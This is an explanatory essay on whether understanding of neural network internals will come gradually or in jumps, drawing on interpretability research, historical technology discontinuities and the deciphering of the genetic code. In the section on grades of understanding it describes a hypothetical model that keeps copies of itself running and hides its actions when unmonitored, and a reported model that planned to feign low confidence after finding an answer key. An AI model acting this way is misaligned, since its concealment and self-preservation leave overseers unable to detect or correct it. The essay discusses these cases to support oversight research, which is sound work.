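# Will understanding of neural network internals arrive gradually or through sudden breakthroughs?

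## What it means to understand a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Instead of writing the rules that such a program follows, engineers run it on large amounts of data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a language model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have tried to recover such strategies for more than a decade. They disagree about how much they have recovered, and it is unclear whether the rest will come piece by piece or in a few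 large jumps.

### From text to activations

A language model works on numbers, so the software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another component consists of neurons, units that each output one number for each input. In the simplest designs, a neuron multiplies each number in the incoming list by a separate weight, adds up the results and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This output is the neuron's activation, a word researchers also use for the whole list of numbers that a part of the network produces while it processes an input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how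 the neuron then adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that the layers pass along. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Anyone who has a model's files can print every weight, record every activation and switch off any neuron to see what changes. Yet nobody can predict from the printed numbers how the model will behave. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why by comparing a neural network to ordinary software. The network's parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training) correspond to a compiled program, which is machine code without variable names. The activations correspond to the computer's memory while the program runs. A single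 weight records only how strongly one activation affects another, so it means nothing to someone who doesn't know what those activations represent, just as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

Researchers cannot avoid this problem by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different texts of just ten tokens. Programmers who reverse-engineer unknown software also face too many inputs to test, but they still succeed because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. Olah hopes to use a network's parameters in the same way. But the method first requires dividing the memory into pieces that each mean something, which has turned out to be very hard in neural networks.

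### Features, circuits and shared neurons

Such a piece is usually called a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is about Colorado". This definition is loose. If a feature has to be something people can put into words, Olah notes, the definition leaves out whatever a network represents that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treated a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. That is sensible, but it does not provide a full list of a network's features, so it is hard to state what share of the network researchers have understood.

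Features connect into circuits, each of which carries out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced several circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of them combines detectors for wheels and windows into a car detector.

Circuits are hard to read because many neurons look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. If every neuron stood for one feature, reading circuits would be slow but straightforward. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. How many neurons count as polysemantic depends partly on where one draws the boundary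 of a concept, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A small example with invented numbers shows how the overlap works. Take two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative as well as positive, and suppose that training has produced these responses:

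| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| About Colorado | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A legal contract | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| A contract about Colorado | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The third row is the sum of the other two. We can tell whether a text is about Colorado by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the Colorado row and adding the results. For the contract about Colorado, this gives 1.4 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 1, and the contract row also gives 1. Both features are present at full strength, and anyone who knows the two rows can recover them exactly. Neuron A's activation alone isn't enough to tell which feature is present, since a value of 0.6 could come from a contract or from a text that is three-quarters about Colorado.

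Superposition begins with a third feature, when there are more features than neurons. Suppose Korean text sets A to −1 and B to 0. On a Korean text about neither subject, the Colorado sum is −0.8 and the contract sum is −0.6, and a later step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes both false signals. On a Korean text about Colorado, A is −0.2 and B is 0.6. The two features nearly cancel, and the sums for "Korean" and "Colorado" both fall from 1 to 0.2. Sharing neurons this way is useful only if such texts are rare.

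Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained tiny networks on artificial data. They had a network compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it packed in extra ones, which caused some interference. Researchers disagree about whether large networks do the same. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls superposition the wrong explanation for the classic cases, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

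Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even though the model is not representing features in overlapping directions.

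A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list of features. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a layer of 512 neurons. For each input it converts the 512 activations into 4,096 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from those numbers:

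activations ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

A "direction" here is a row like those in the table above. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features in use, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with as few features as it can. Without the second penalty, it would have little chance of finding the right directions, because there are infinitely many ways to write 512 numbers as a mixture of 4,096 directions. Given enough texts like those in the example, a sparse autoencoder should find the Colorado, contract and Korean directions, but it would not label them. To do that, a person or another model has to look at the texts on which each feature is active and guess what they have in common.

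### Three grades of understanding

Understanding a neural network can mean different things. In the most demanding sense, it means explaining the whole network in terms of its parts, completely enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Nobody has such an explanation for any language model in commercial use.

A partial explanation is a tested mechanism for one behaviour on a limited range of inputs. Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors, a family of neurons in InceptionV1, is an early, careful example. They showed the neurons photographs and artificial curves, rotated the images to see which neuron took over from which, and finally built a replacement circuit by setting its weights by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, though they allowed that the neurons might respond to something else in rare cases. In language models the range is often narrower. For example, Willison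 (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a method that traces the intermediate steps from "a specific input prompt" to the model's response.

The word "tested" matters in that definition because an explanation that merely sounds right is very weak evidence of understanding. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis of the time picked out brain regions that seemed to track the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

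The least demanding grade of understanding is a readout, which shows what a network is representing at a given moment but not the mechanism behind it. The simplest kind is a probe. To build one for cats, researchers average a model's activations over many texts about cats, then check how closely later activations point in the same direction as that average. More recent tools use a second model to describe activations in plain language, and Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the interpreting model is itself a black box and tends to guess when it lacks the answer.

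The differences are clearest in an imagined case. Suppose a company trains a model to maintain its software, and the model acquires the unintended goal of keeping copies of itself running. It behaves perfectly in tests and acts on the goal only when it finds no sign of monitoring.

An overseer with a readout could screen every session and might catch the goal while it is active. In a similar test recounted by Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's Mythos model came across the answer key to its task, and a readout described a plan to give the right answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". But if the readout shows nothing, the overseer learns little, because the model may have no such goal, the goal may be inactive in that session, or the model may represent it in a form that the tool translates badly.

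A partial explanation would cover one behavior in more depth. Researchers might trace how the model decides whether to record its own actions in a log, find a circuit that detects signs of monitoring, and show that the model logs honestly when they switch the circuit off. The overseer would then know why the model hides its actions in that kind of task and could perhaps stop it. The overseer still wouldn't know whether the same goal also shapes the model's emails through other circuits. Researchers would also have needed a reason to study logging in the first place.

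A full account would let the overseer list the conditions under which the goal affects the model's output. If a different model had no such goal, a full account would let the overseer establish that, which neither of the lesser grades of understanding can do.

At Anthropic, one team trained a model to have a concealed objective, and four other teams investigated the model without being told what it was. The organisers could check their answers because the first team had planted the objective. For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so findings can't be checked this way.

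### Why the date matters

Unlike the genetic code, which stayed the same while biologists worked it out, language models are replaced by new ones before researchers have finished studying them. How much this sets researchers back depends on whether similar features and circuits form in different networks, as Olah and colleagues conjectured in 2020 in a claim they labelled speculative. If they do, an explanation of an old model helps explain the new one; otherwise, researchers have to redo part of the work with each generation.

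Meanwhile, the easier ways of monitoring a model are becoming less effective. Overseers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. When a model does this, more of what an overseer would want to know exists only in its activations.

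Two large research groups have already changed their aims with the time available in mind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey describes a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term programme to understand networks fully to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These decisions suggest that the grades are separate goals that compete for the same researchers, and that a better readout need not bring a full account any closer.

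Plans for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, require different levels of understanding. A developer who wants an alarm on a model already in use needs a good readout now. A developer who wants to certify that a model has no concealed goals before letting it train its successors needs something close to a full account by the time of that decision.

Progress also looks different depending on what one counts. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Both could be right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what billions of connections between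 neurons do together.

To use evidence to judge whether progress will be gradual or sudden, we first have to specify the grade of understanding (a full account, a partial explanation or a readout), how it is measured, and when it is needed. We can then ask whether that measure is likely to rise in small steps or in a few jumps, and whether it will get high enough before somebody has to rely on that understanding. The answers may differ between grades.

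## How to tell gradual progress from a sudden breakthrough

A discontinuity is a jump on some measure of progress. To size it, we divide the jump by the earlier yearly rate, which gives the years of progress gained at once, and then subtract the years that actually passed. The research group AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, used this calculation in its survey of past technologies, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains:

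discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time prevents catching up after a long pause from counting as a breakthrough. If the measure stays flat for a century and then gains the expected 200 units all at once, the discontinuity is zero.

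Computer chess provides a real example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association used to play programs against one another and rate them on the Elo scale, where a wider gap means the stronger player wins more often. The top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. A year later it was 3238. That 303-point gain would have taken 5.3 years at the earlier rate but took one, putting the top rating 4.3 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives four years. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the same jump to 2007 and gives a bit over five, apparently without subtracting the year that passed.

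Some of the jump came from a change in testing hardware. The association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Without those points, the discontinuity is only about two years of progress. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dismisses the jump as an artefact of this one list, though AI Impacts cites large jumps on two other lists that had not changed their hardware. The top rating then barely moved for the next few years. By the end of 2012 it was 3221, almost exactly where the old trend would have put it, so the jump gave people a much stronger chess program in 2009 but made no difference by 2013.

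### Fast progress without a jump

Progress can also be very fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes this distinction for AI, and it applies equally to interpretability. Suppose researchers can explain 1% of a model's behaviours, and this share doubles every year. After six years they can explain 64%, half of it gained in the last year. Someone who had expected a straight line would measure a discontinuity of about four years at the end, while someone who had noticed the doubling would measure none.

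The size of a jump depends on the curve progress was expected to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

The rate of progress can change abruptly without a jump in the level reached. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to ten years of progress relative to a straight line through all the records, because the new records came so close together. An overseer waiting for better interpretability tools would still care a great deal about such a change in rate.

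### Five events behind one word

People use "breakthrough" for at least five events. The first is the key step, a finding after which the remaining work is largely routine. The second is the filling-in, the routine work that extends the key step to the whole system. The third is an independent check, which compares the explanation with evidence that wasn't used to develop it and could show it to be wrong. The fourth is acceptance by experts, and the fifth is practical use. These events can be years apart, and they don't always come in this order.

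Whether progress looks gradual or sudden can depend heavily on which event one dates, as the history of superconductors shows. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. After the first one was discovered in 1911, the record temperature rose slowly, and physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 two researchers found one at around that limit in a ceramic, which was a surprising material. This was the key step because it pointed to a whole family of similar materials, but it raised the temperature record only modestly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) estimates the rise as equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate, but doesn't consider it a clear break from an already uneven trend. The clear break came from follow-up work in 1987, when a related material passed 90 kelvin,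 a jump equal to 140 years of progress. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The original discovery was also accepted quickly, and it won a Nobel Prize in 1987.

Transatlantic telegraphy took eight years to go from a successful demonstration to practical use. The cable of 1858 carried messages for about a month before its insulation failed. New York had celebrated it with parades, but the public lost confidence after the failure, and the project's main backer could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The next working cable opened in 1866. Penicillin had a more gradual effect than its fame suggests, at least on syphilis. US deaths from the disease show no sudden drop equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and their steepest fall began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An effective treatment already existed, and much of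 penicillin's advantage was that it was far less unpleasant to take.

Key steps are a poor test of whether a field progresses suddenly, because an insight usually comes at a particular time and looks sudden whatever happens before and after it. The formula also makes anything that starts from zero look sudden. The first scooter of a new model raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts excludes cases like this. It is more useful to ask how much of the eventual understanding arrived with the key step, and how long it then took to check that step and produce something people could use.

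### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies progress suddenly, to help judge whether AI might. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then looked for historical data. The investigation covers 38 trends in 21 areas and lists 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least 100 years. Twenty of the trends had at least one of the 88 discontinuities, and 15 had at least one of the larger ones.

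The jumps were concentrated in one kind of measure:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Total books produced | 8 | 5 | 4 |

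A "feature" here means a quality that is good to have but is not the product's main purpose. Features may jump so often because a builder willing to sacrifice everything else can push a single quality very far. The Paris Gun of 1918 shot shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. The huge steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. Interpretability has measures of this sort, such as the number of features (in the machine-learning sense) that a sparse autoencoder finds. A sudden rise in that number would be less informative than a smaller rise in how often investigators find a concealed objective planted in a model.

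Many of the 88 jumps may also be noise around an unclear trend, so Grace judged which ones clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced such a jump of at least 100 years. These were the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun, the 1987 superconductor, the two telegraph cables, an Egyptian pyramid, the George Washington Bridge, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Such jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend and 38% in trends that had at least one, so even there most progress came at other times. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds up (Grace calls it a quick observation), a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

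These figures don't show how common jumps are in general, because people had nominated the cases for looking sudden. AI Impacts therefore treats the share of trends with a clear jump of at least 100 years, 12 of the 38 or 32%, as a rough upper bound for technology as a whole. For a later estimate, one person tried to avoid this problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. They judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. They classed 12 of the discontinuities as big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which makes 4 in 50, or 8%. This is probably the better starting point for an arbitrary technology, but it is still rough, because the judgements came mostly from encyclopedia articles and the person making them was already interested in discontinuities.

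Neither percentage transfers easily to interpretability. The field is little more than a decade old, so on a straight-line trend a 100-year jump would have to be roughly ten times as large as all its progress so far. That may be impossible on a score capped at 100%. If researchers had explained 20% of a network in ten years, explaining the rest overnight would be a discontinuity of only 40 years.

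A more basic objection from critics is that almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, and most governments were still caught unprepared. On this view, we should ask whether a change came faster than the people affected could respond. That seems right for planning, but it doesn't make the historical measurements useless, because a smooth curve gives anyone watching it some warning, which a jump may not.

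### Whether insights arrive differently

The technology data give only weak support to the idea that insights into neural networks will come all at once. That expectation is natural because understanding a network may be more like solving a mathematical problem than building a larger ship. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors both followed surprises in basic science, but Grace found that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

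Mathematics offers a more direct test, because the dates when a conjecture (a statement proposed without proof) was posed and resolved are often known. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses conjectures collected from Wikipedia to estimate that the share still open halves roughly every 117 years. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) studies 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 still open. Its best simple model gives each open conjecture a 1% chance of being resolved per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69 years.

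Under such a model, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is no more likely to be solved next year than a new one. But the total number of solved conjectures can grow fairly steadily. With 84 open conjectures and a 1% chance of solving each one in a given year, mathematicians would solve one about every 14 months.

This suggests one way interpretability could be both sudden and gradual. If a full account of a network depends on a single missing idea, it could come at any time, with little warning. If it depends on many separate ideas, researchers will make visible progress as they find them, but they won't have the full account until they find the last one. If ten independent problems each had a 1% chance of being solved each year, solving them all would take 293 years on average, with the last 100 spent on the final problem. Interpretability may not progress at the same rate as famous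 conjectures, but the proportions would be the same at any constant rate.

The evidence for a constant rate is weak. Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions fit their data about as well, and that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the underlying pattern. Conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous enough to make the list, so the typical wait is probably shorter than these numbers imply. The data also predate the wave of AI-made proofs that djbinder (2026) documents in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. And a conjecture counts as open until somebody completes the proof, however many partial results come first, so data of this kind would show a jump even if the mathematics behind it had advanced a little every year.

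### How a measure can create or hide a jump

The same thing happens in engineering whenever a measure ignores progress below some threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liners would reach in 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster over the next 16 years, but none of this appeared in the speed record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when a modified bomber crossed in one flight. It was around four times as fast as the best liner, and the record jumped by the equivalent of about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate.

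Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. They coast for most of their flight, so they need a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far beyond any aeroplane of the 1950s. The speed record therefore had to jump as soon as the first one worked. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

Two reasonable measures of the same event can also give different results. For a message of 140 characters, the telegraph cable of 1858 was a discontinuity of more than 2,000 years. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. In chess, progress looks sudden if the measure is whether a machine can beat the world champion, which IBM's Deep Blue first did in May 1997 by defeating Garry Kasparov, but the Swedish ratings of ordinary chess programs show nothing unusual that year.

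Other measures hide jumps. AI Impacts had figures for European book production only every 50 or 100 years, too far apart to show whether a rise took a century or a year. An average over many tasks can also hide a sudden advance in one of them, which would matter if that task were detecting concealed goals.

An invented example shows how a threshold would affect interpretability. Suppose that an explanation of some behaviour has ten parts, and that the chance of getting each part right rises by ten percentage points a year. One score counts correct parts. A stricter score counts only explanations in which all ten parts are correct. If errors in different parts are independent, the scores develop like this:

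| Year | Correct parts | Fully correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers improve at the same pace throughout, and the count of correct parts has no discontinuity. But the strict score stays near zero for three years and then gains 65 points in the final year, a discontinuity of about six and a half years of progress on a straight-line trend.

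The value of a full account is closer to all-or-nothing, because a single unexplained part might contain the hidden behaviour. Readouts and partial explanations are useful long before they cover everything, so their value should grow more evenly. Steady work could therefore produce a full account that seems sudden to people who had only checked whether one existed yet, while people who had counted the correct parts would have expected it for years.

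## The genetic code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and with minor exceptions all living things build them from the same 20 kinds. DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit called bases, written A, C, G and T. The genetic code is the set of rules that relates one chain to the other. A cell copies a stretch of its DNA into RNA, a similar molecule with the base U in place of T. Particles called ribosomes then move along the RNA and join amino acids in the order its bases specify. Three neighbouring bases, called a codon, specify one amino acid or the end of the chain. Four bases can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, so the whole code fits in a table with 64 entries.

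When James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, biologists knew none of these entries and did not know how many bases made up a codon. By 1966 they had nearly the whole table. Progress is unusually easy to count here because the number of entries is fixed.

### Three theories that all gave the number 20

Before anyone could test their ideas about the code, theorists looked for schemes in which four bases naturally yield 20 amino acids. According to Stegmann (2016), the cosmologist George Gamow was the first to base one on the double helix, and he submitted it in October 1953. His "diamond code" appeared the next year. In this scheme, as *Discovery of Proteomic Code with mRNA Assisted Protein Folding* describes it, the bases along a groove of the DNA molecule form cavities of different shapes, each of which attracts one kind of amino acid. Four bases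 surround each cavity. Two of them form a pair across it, and the other two sit above and below. DNA has only two kinds of pair, A with T and C with G. If mirror-image cavities count as the same, the other two bases can form ten combinations, which gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of cavity.

Because neighbouring cavities share bases, the scheme wrongly predicted that changing one base would usually alter several amino acids in a row. *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (Crick, Barnett and colleagues, 1961) cites experiments in which chemically induced mutations in a virus usually changed only one amino acid at a time. The abnormal human haemoglobins that biologists had studied in detail also showed only single changes.

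By 1955 Gamow and Martynas Yčas had moved to a code of separate triplets. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, the order of the bases in a triplet was irrelevant, so AAC, ACA and CAA would all stand for the same amino acid. This code also gives 20 kinds of triplet: 4 that use a single base, 12 that use two different bases and 4 that use three.

In *Comma-less Codes* (May 1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel arrived at 20 in a third way. They started from the problem that RNA has no gaps between codons, so GACCUGCUA could be read as GAC, CUG, CUA or, starting one base later, as ACC, UGC and so on. They supposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that a message read from the wrong base contains none of these. Biologists now call such a code comma-free.

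This requirement rules out most triplets. AAA cannot stand for an amino acid, because two in a row would give AAAAAA, in which AAA also appears at the wrong starting points. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU. The other 60 triplets form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others. Two ACGs in a row give ACGACG, which contains both CGA and GAC at wrong starting points, so each set can supply at most one codon:

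(64 − 4) ÷ 3 = 20

Crick, Griffith and Orgel also showed that a code can reach this limit. One way is to put the bases in a fixed order, such as A, C, G, U, and accept a triplet only if its middle base comes later than its first and no earlier than its third. That allows 2 triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, for a total of 20. For example, ACA and CUG both pass, and together they give ACACUG. Starting one or two bases late gives the misreadings CAC and ACU, which both fail.

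The mathematics is correct, but cells don't have the problem it solves. They start at a fixed point and read in threes, so they can use almost any triplet. The 1956 note mentioned a fixed starting point as a possible answer but set it aside because there was no evidence either way. It said only that the idea might conceivably matter biologically and that "in any case it makes a nice problem".

The match with 20 was also weaker evidence than it looked. Three incompatible schemes produced it, so at least two did so by coincidence, and all three sets of theorists knew the target before they chose their assumptions. Even the target depended on some judgement about which amino acids to count. Gamow's first list of 20 included some rare ones that don't belong and left out others that do.

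### The first codon

Marshall Nirenberg, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health who was not one of these theorists, came to the decisive experiment through a different question. In 1959 he began testing whether RNA or DNA directs protein synthesis outside living cells. In *Deciphering the genetic code*, Nirenberg (2004) recalls expecting to spend two years just setting up the system. A colleague called the plan "suicidal" for someone starting a career.

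Heinrich Matthaei joined about a year and a half later, and in 1961 the two tested an artificial RNA made only of U. The experiment had four steps:

1. They ground up *E. coli* bacteria and spun the mixture to remove intact cells and debris. The remaining extract could still make protein.
2. They added an enzyme that destroys DNA and kept the extract warm for 40 minutes, by which time it had almost stopped making protein from the bacteria's own instructions.
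3. They prepared 20 solutions containing all the amino acids, with a different one radioactive in each, and added the U-only RNA.
4. They used acid to make the protein settle out, washed away the loose amino acids and measured the radioactivity that was left.

Only one amino acid, phenylalanine, gave a large response. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961) reports 44 counts per minute per milligram of protein without the artificial RNA and 39,800 with it. RNA made only of A or only of C left the phenylalanine count about the same. Like a pure chain of phenylalanine, the product did not dissolve in 16 solvents but did dissolve in an unusual acid mixture.

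Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that one or more Us stand for phenylalanine, but they couldn't yet tell how many. If it was three, the codon was UUU, which a comma-free code forbids. Before the paper went to print, they added a note that RNA made only of Cs produces chains of another amino acid, proline.

This advance seemed sudden to the theorists, but the biochemistry behind it had been improving for years. Several laboratories were already making protein in cell extracts, and Nirenberg recounts that at least three independently thought of adding artificial RNA. In Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York, Mirko Beljansky spent a year trying RNA made only of A. The extract probably did make chains of lysine, the amino acid for AAA, but these stay dissolved in the acid he used to collect protein. A member of Watson's laboratory missed the result for the same reason. Without Nirenberg and Matthaei,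 somebody else would probably have found a first codon within a few years.

### Why codons have three bases

Crick, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues found the size of a codon by a completely different method, which they published at the end of 1961. They studied a virus that can grow on one strain of bacteria only if a particular gene works. Certain chemicals produce mutations that seemed to add or remove a single base in this gene. Such a mutation shifts the reading of everything after it, as a made-up message shows (X marks an added base):

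| Bases added | Message, read in threes |
|---|---|
| None | ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC ABC |
| One | ABC XAB CAB CAB CAB CAB C |
| Two | ABC XAB XCA BCA BCA BCA BC |
| Three | ABC XAB XCA XBC ABC ABC ABC |

With three additions, the reading is wrong for a short stretch and then correct again. If that stretch codes for a part of the protein that matters little, the gene should still work.

The researchers could sort their mutations into two opposite kinds without knowing which were additions and which were removals. The gene failed in all 14 combinations of two mutations of the same kind and worked in all six combinations of three. The researchers also correctly predicted the results of all 28 pairs of opposite kinds, including nine they expected to fail because the shifted stretch would contain an unreadable triplet. Crick (1963) adds in *On the Genetic Code* that the gene failed with four or five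 mutations of the same kind and worked with six.

These experiments did not fully exclude codons of six bases, but they counted against the comma-free code. If only 20 of the 64 triplets coded for amino acids, a shifted stretch of ten triplets would have about one chance in 100,000 of consisting entirely of coding triplets. The shifted genes worked far too often for that, so Crick and colleagues inferred that most amino acids probably have more than one codon. They reached these conclusions without identifying any codons themselves. Cobb (2021), in *A breakthrough from 60 years ago*, praises the paper's "elegant argumentation". Unlike the earlier theories, the argument led to predictions that Crick and colleagues could test immediately.

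The paper ends by forecasting that the code "may well be solved within a year" if codons had three bases and the code was the same throughout nature. Both conditions held, apart from small variations in some organisms, but solving the code took about five years.

### Filling in the table

Nirenberg's group and Ochoa's now raced to assign the remaining codons. They made RNA with two or more bases in random order, then compared how often each amino acid entered the protein with how often each triplet should occur. Suppose an RNA is 80% A and 20% C. AAA should make up 51.2% of its triplets, each triplet with two As and one C 12.8%, and each with one A and two Cs 3.2%. An amino acid that enters the protein a quarter as often as lysine (AAA) therefore probably has a codon with two As and one C. Such experiments indicated two As and one C for asparagine and glutamine, and one A and two Cs for histidine.

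By about 1964 the two groups had worked out which bases roughly 50 codons contained. But their method could not distinguish AAC from ACA or CAA, and it produced some errors. Nirenberg (1968), in *The genetic code*, reports that later tests confirmed 43 of the 50 compositions. Biologists had also suspected at first that every codon must contain a U. In December 1962 Crick judged that almost all the proposed assignments were still unproven.

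In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to determine the order of the bases in a codon. They mixed ribosomes with pieces of RNA three bases long and with transfer RNA, small molecules that each carry one kind of amino acid to the ribosome and recognise its codons. The amino acid was radioactive. They then poured the mixture through a filter that caught the ribosomes and anything attached to them but let loose transfer RNA through. If the filter was radioactive, the triplet was a codon for that amino acid. *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis* (1964) reports that UUU, AAA and CCC made the expected transfer RNAs attach to the ribosomes and that pieces of two bases did not, which was also direct chemical evidence that codons have three bases.

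After that, the main difficulty was making the triplets, most of which no chemist had synthesized before. Nirenberg and ten colleagues took about a year to make all 64 and test each against 20 amino acids, or 1,280 combinations. They had published the sequences of 54 codons by the time Har Gobind Khorana's group reported its own results with triplets.

Khorana also made long RNA chains with a known repeating pattern. The chain UCUCUC… contains only the alternating codons UCU and CUC, and it produced a protein in which serine alternates with leucine. This result alone does not show which codon stands for which amino acid. The binding test could often settle that, but Khorana (1968), in *Nucleic acid synthesis in the study of the genetic code*, warns that it was not completely reliable. Some triplets attached the wrong transfer RNA, and some real codons attached none. Biologists worked out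 most of the table by combining the two methods, often with evidence from living cells.

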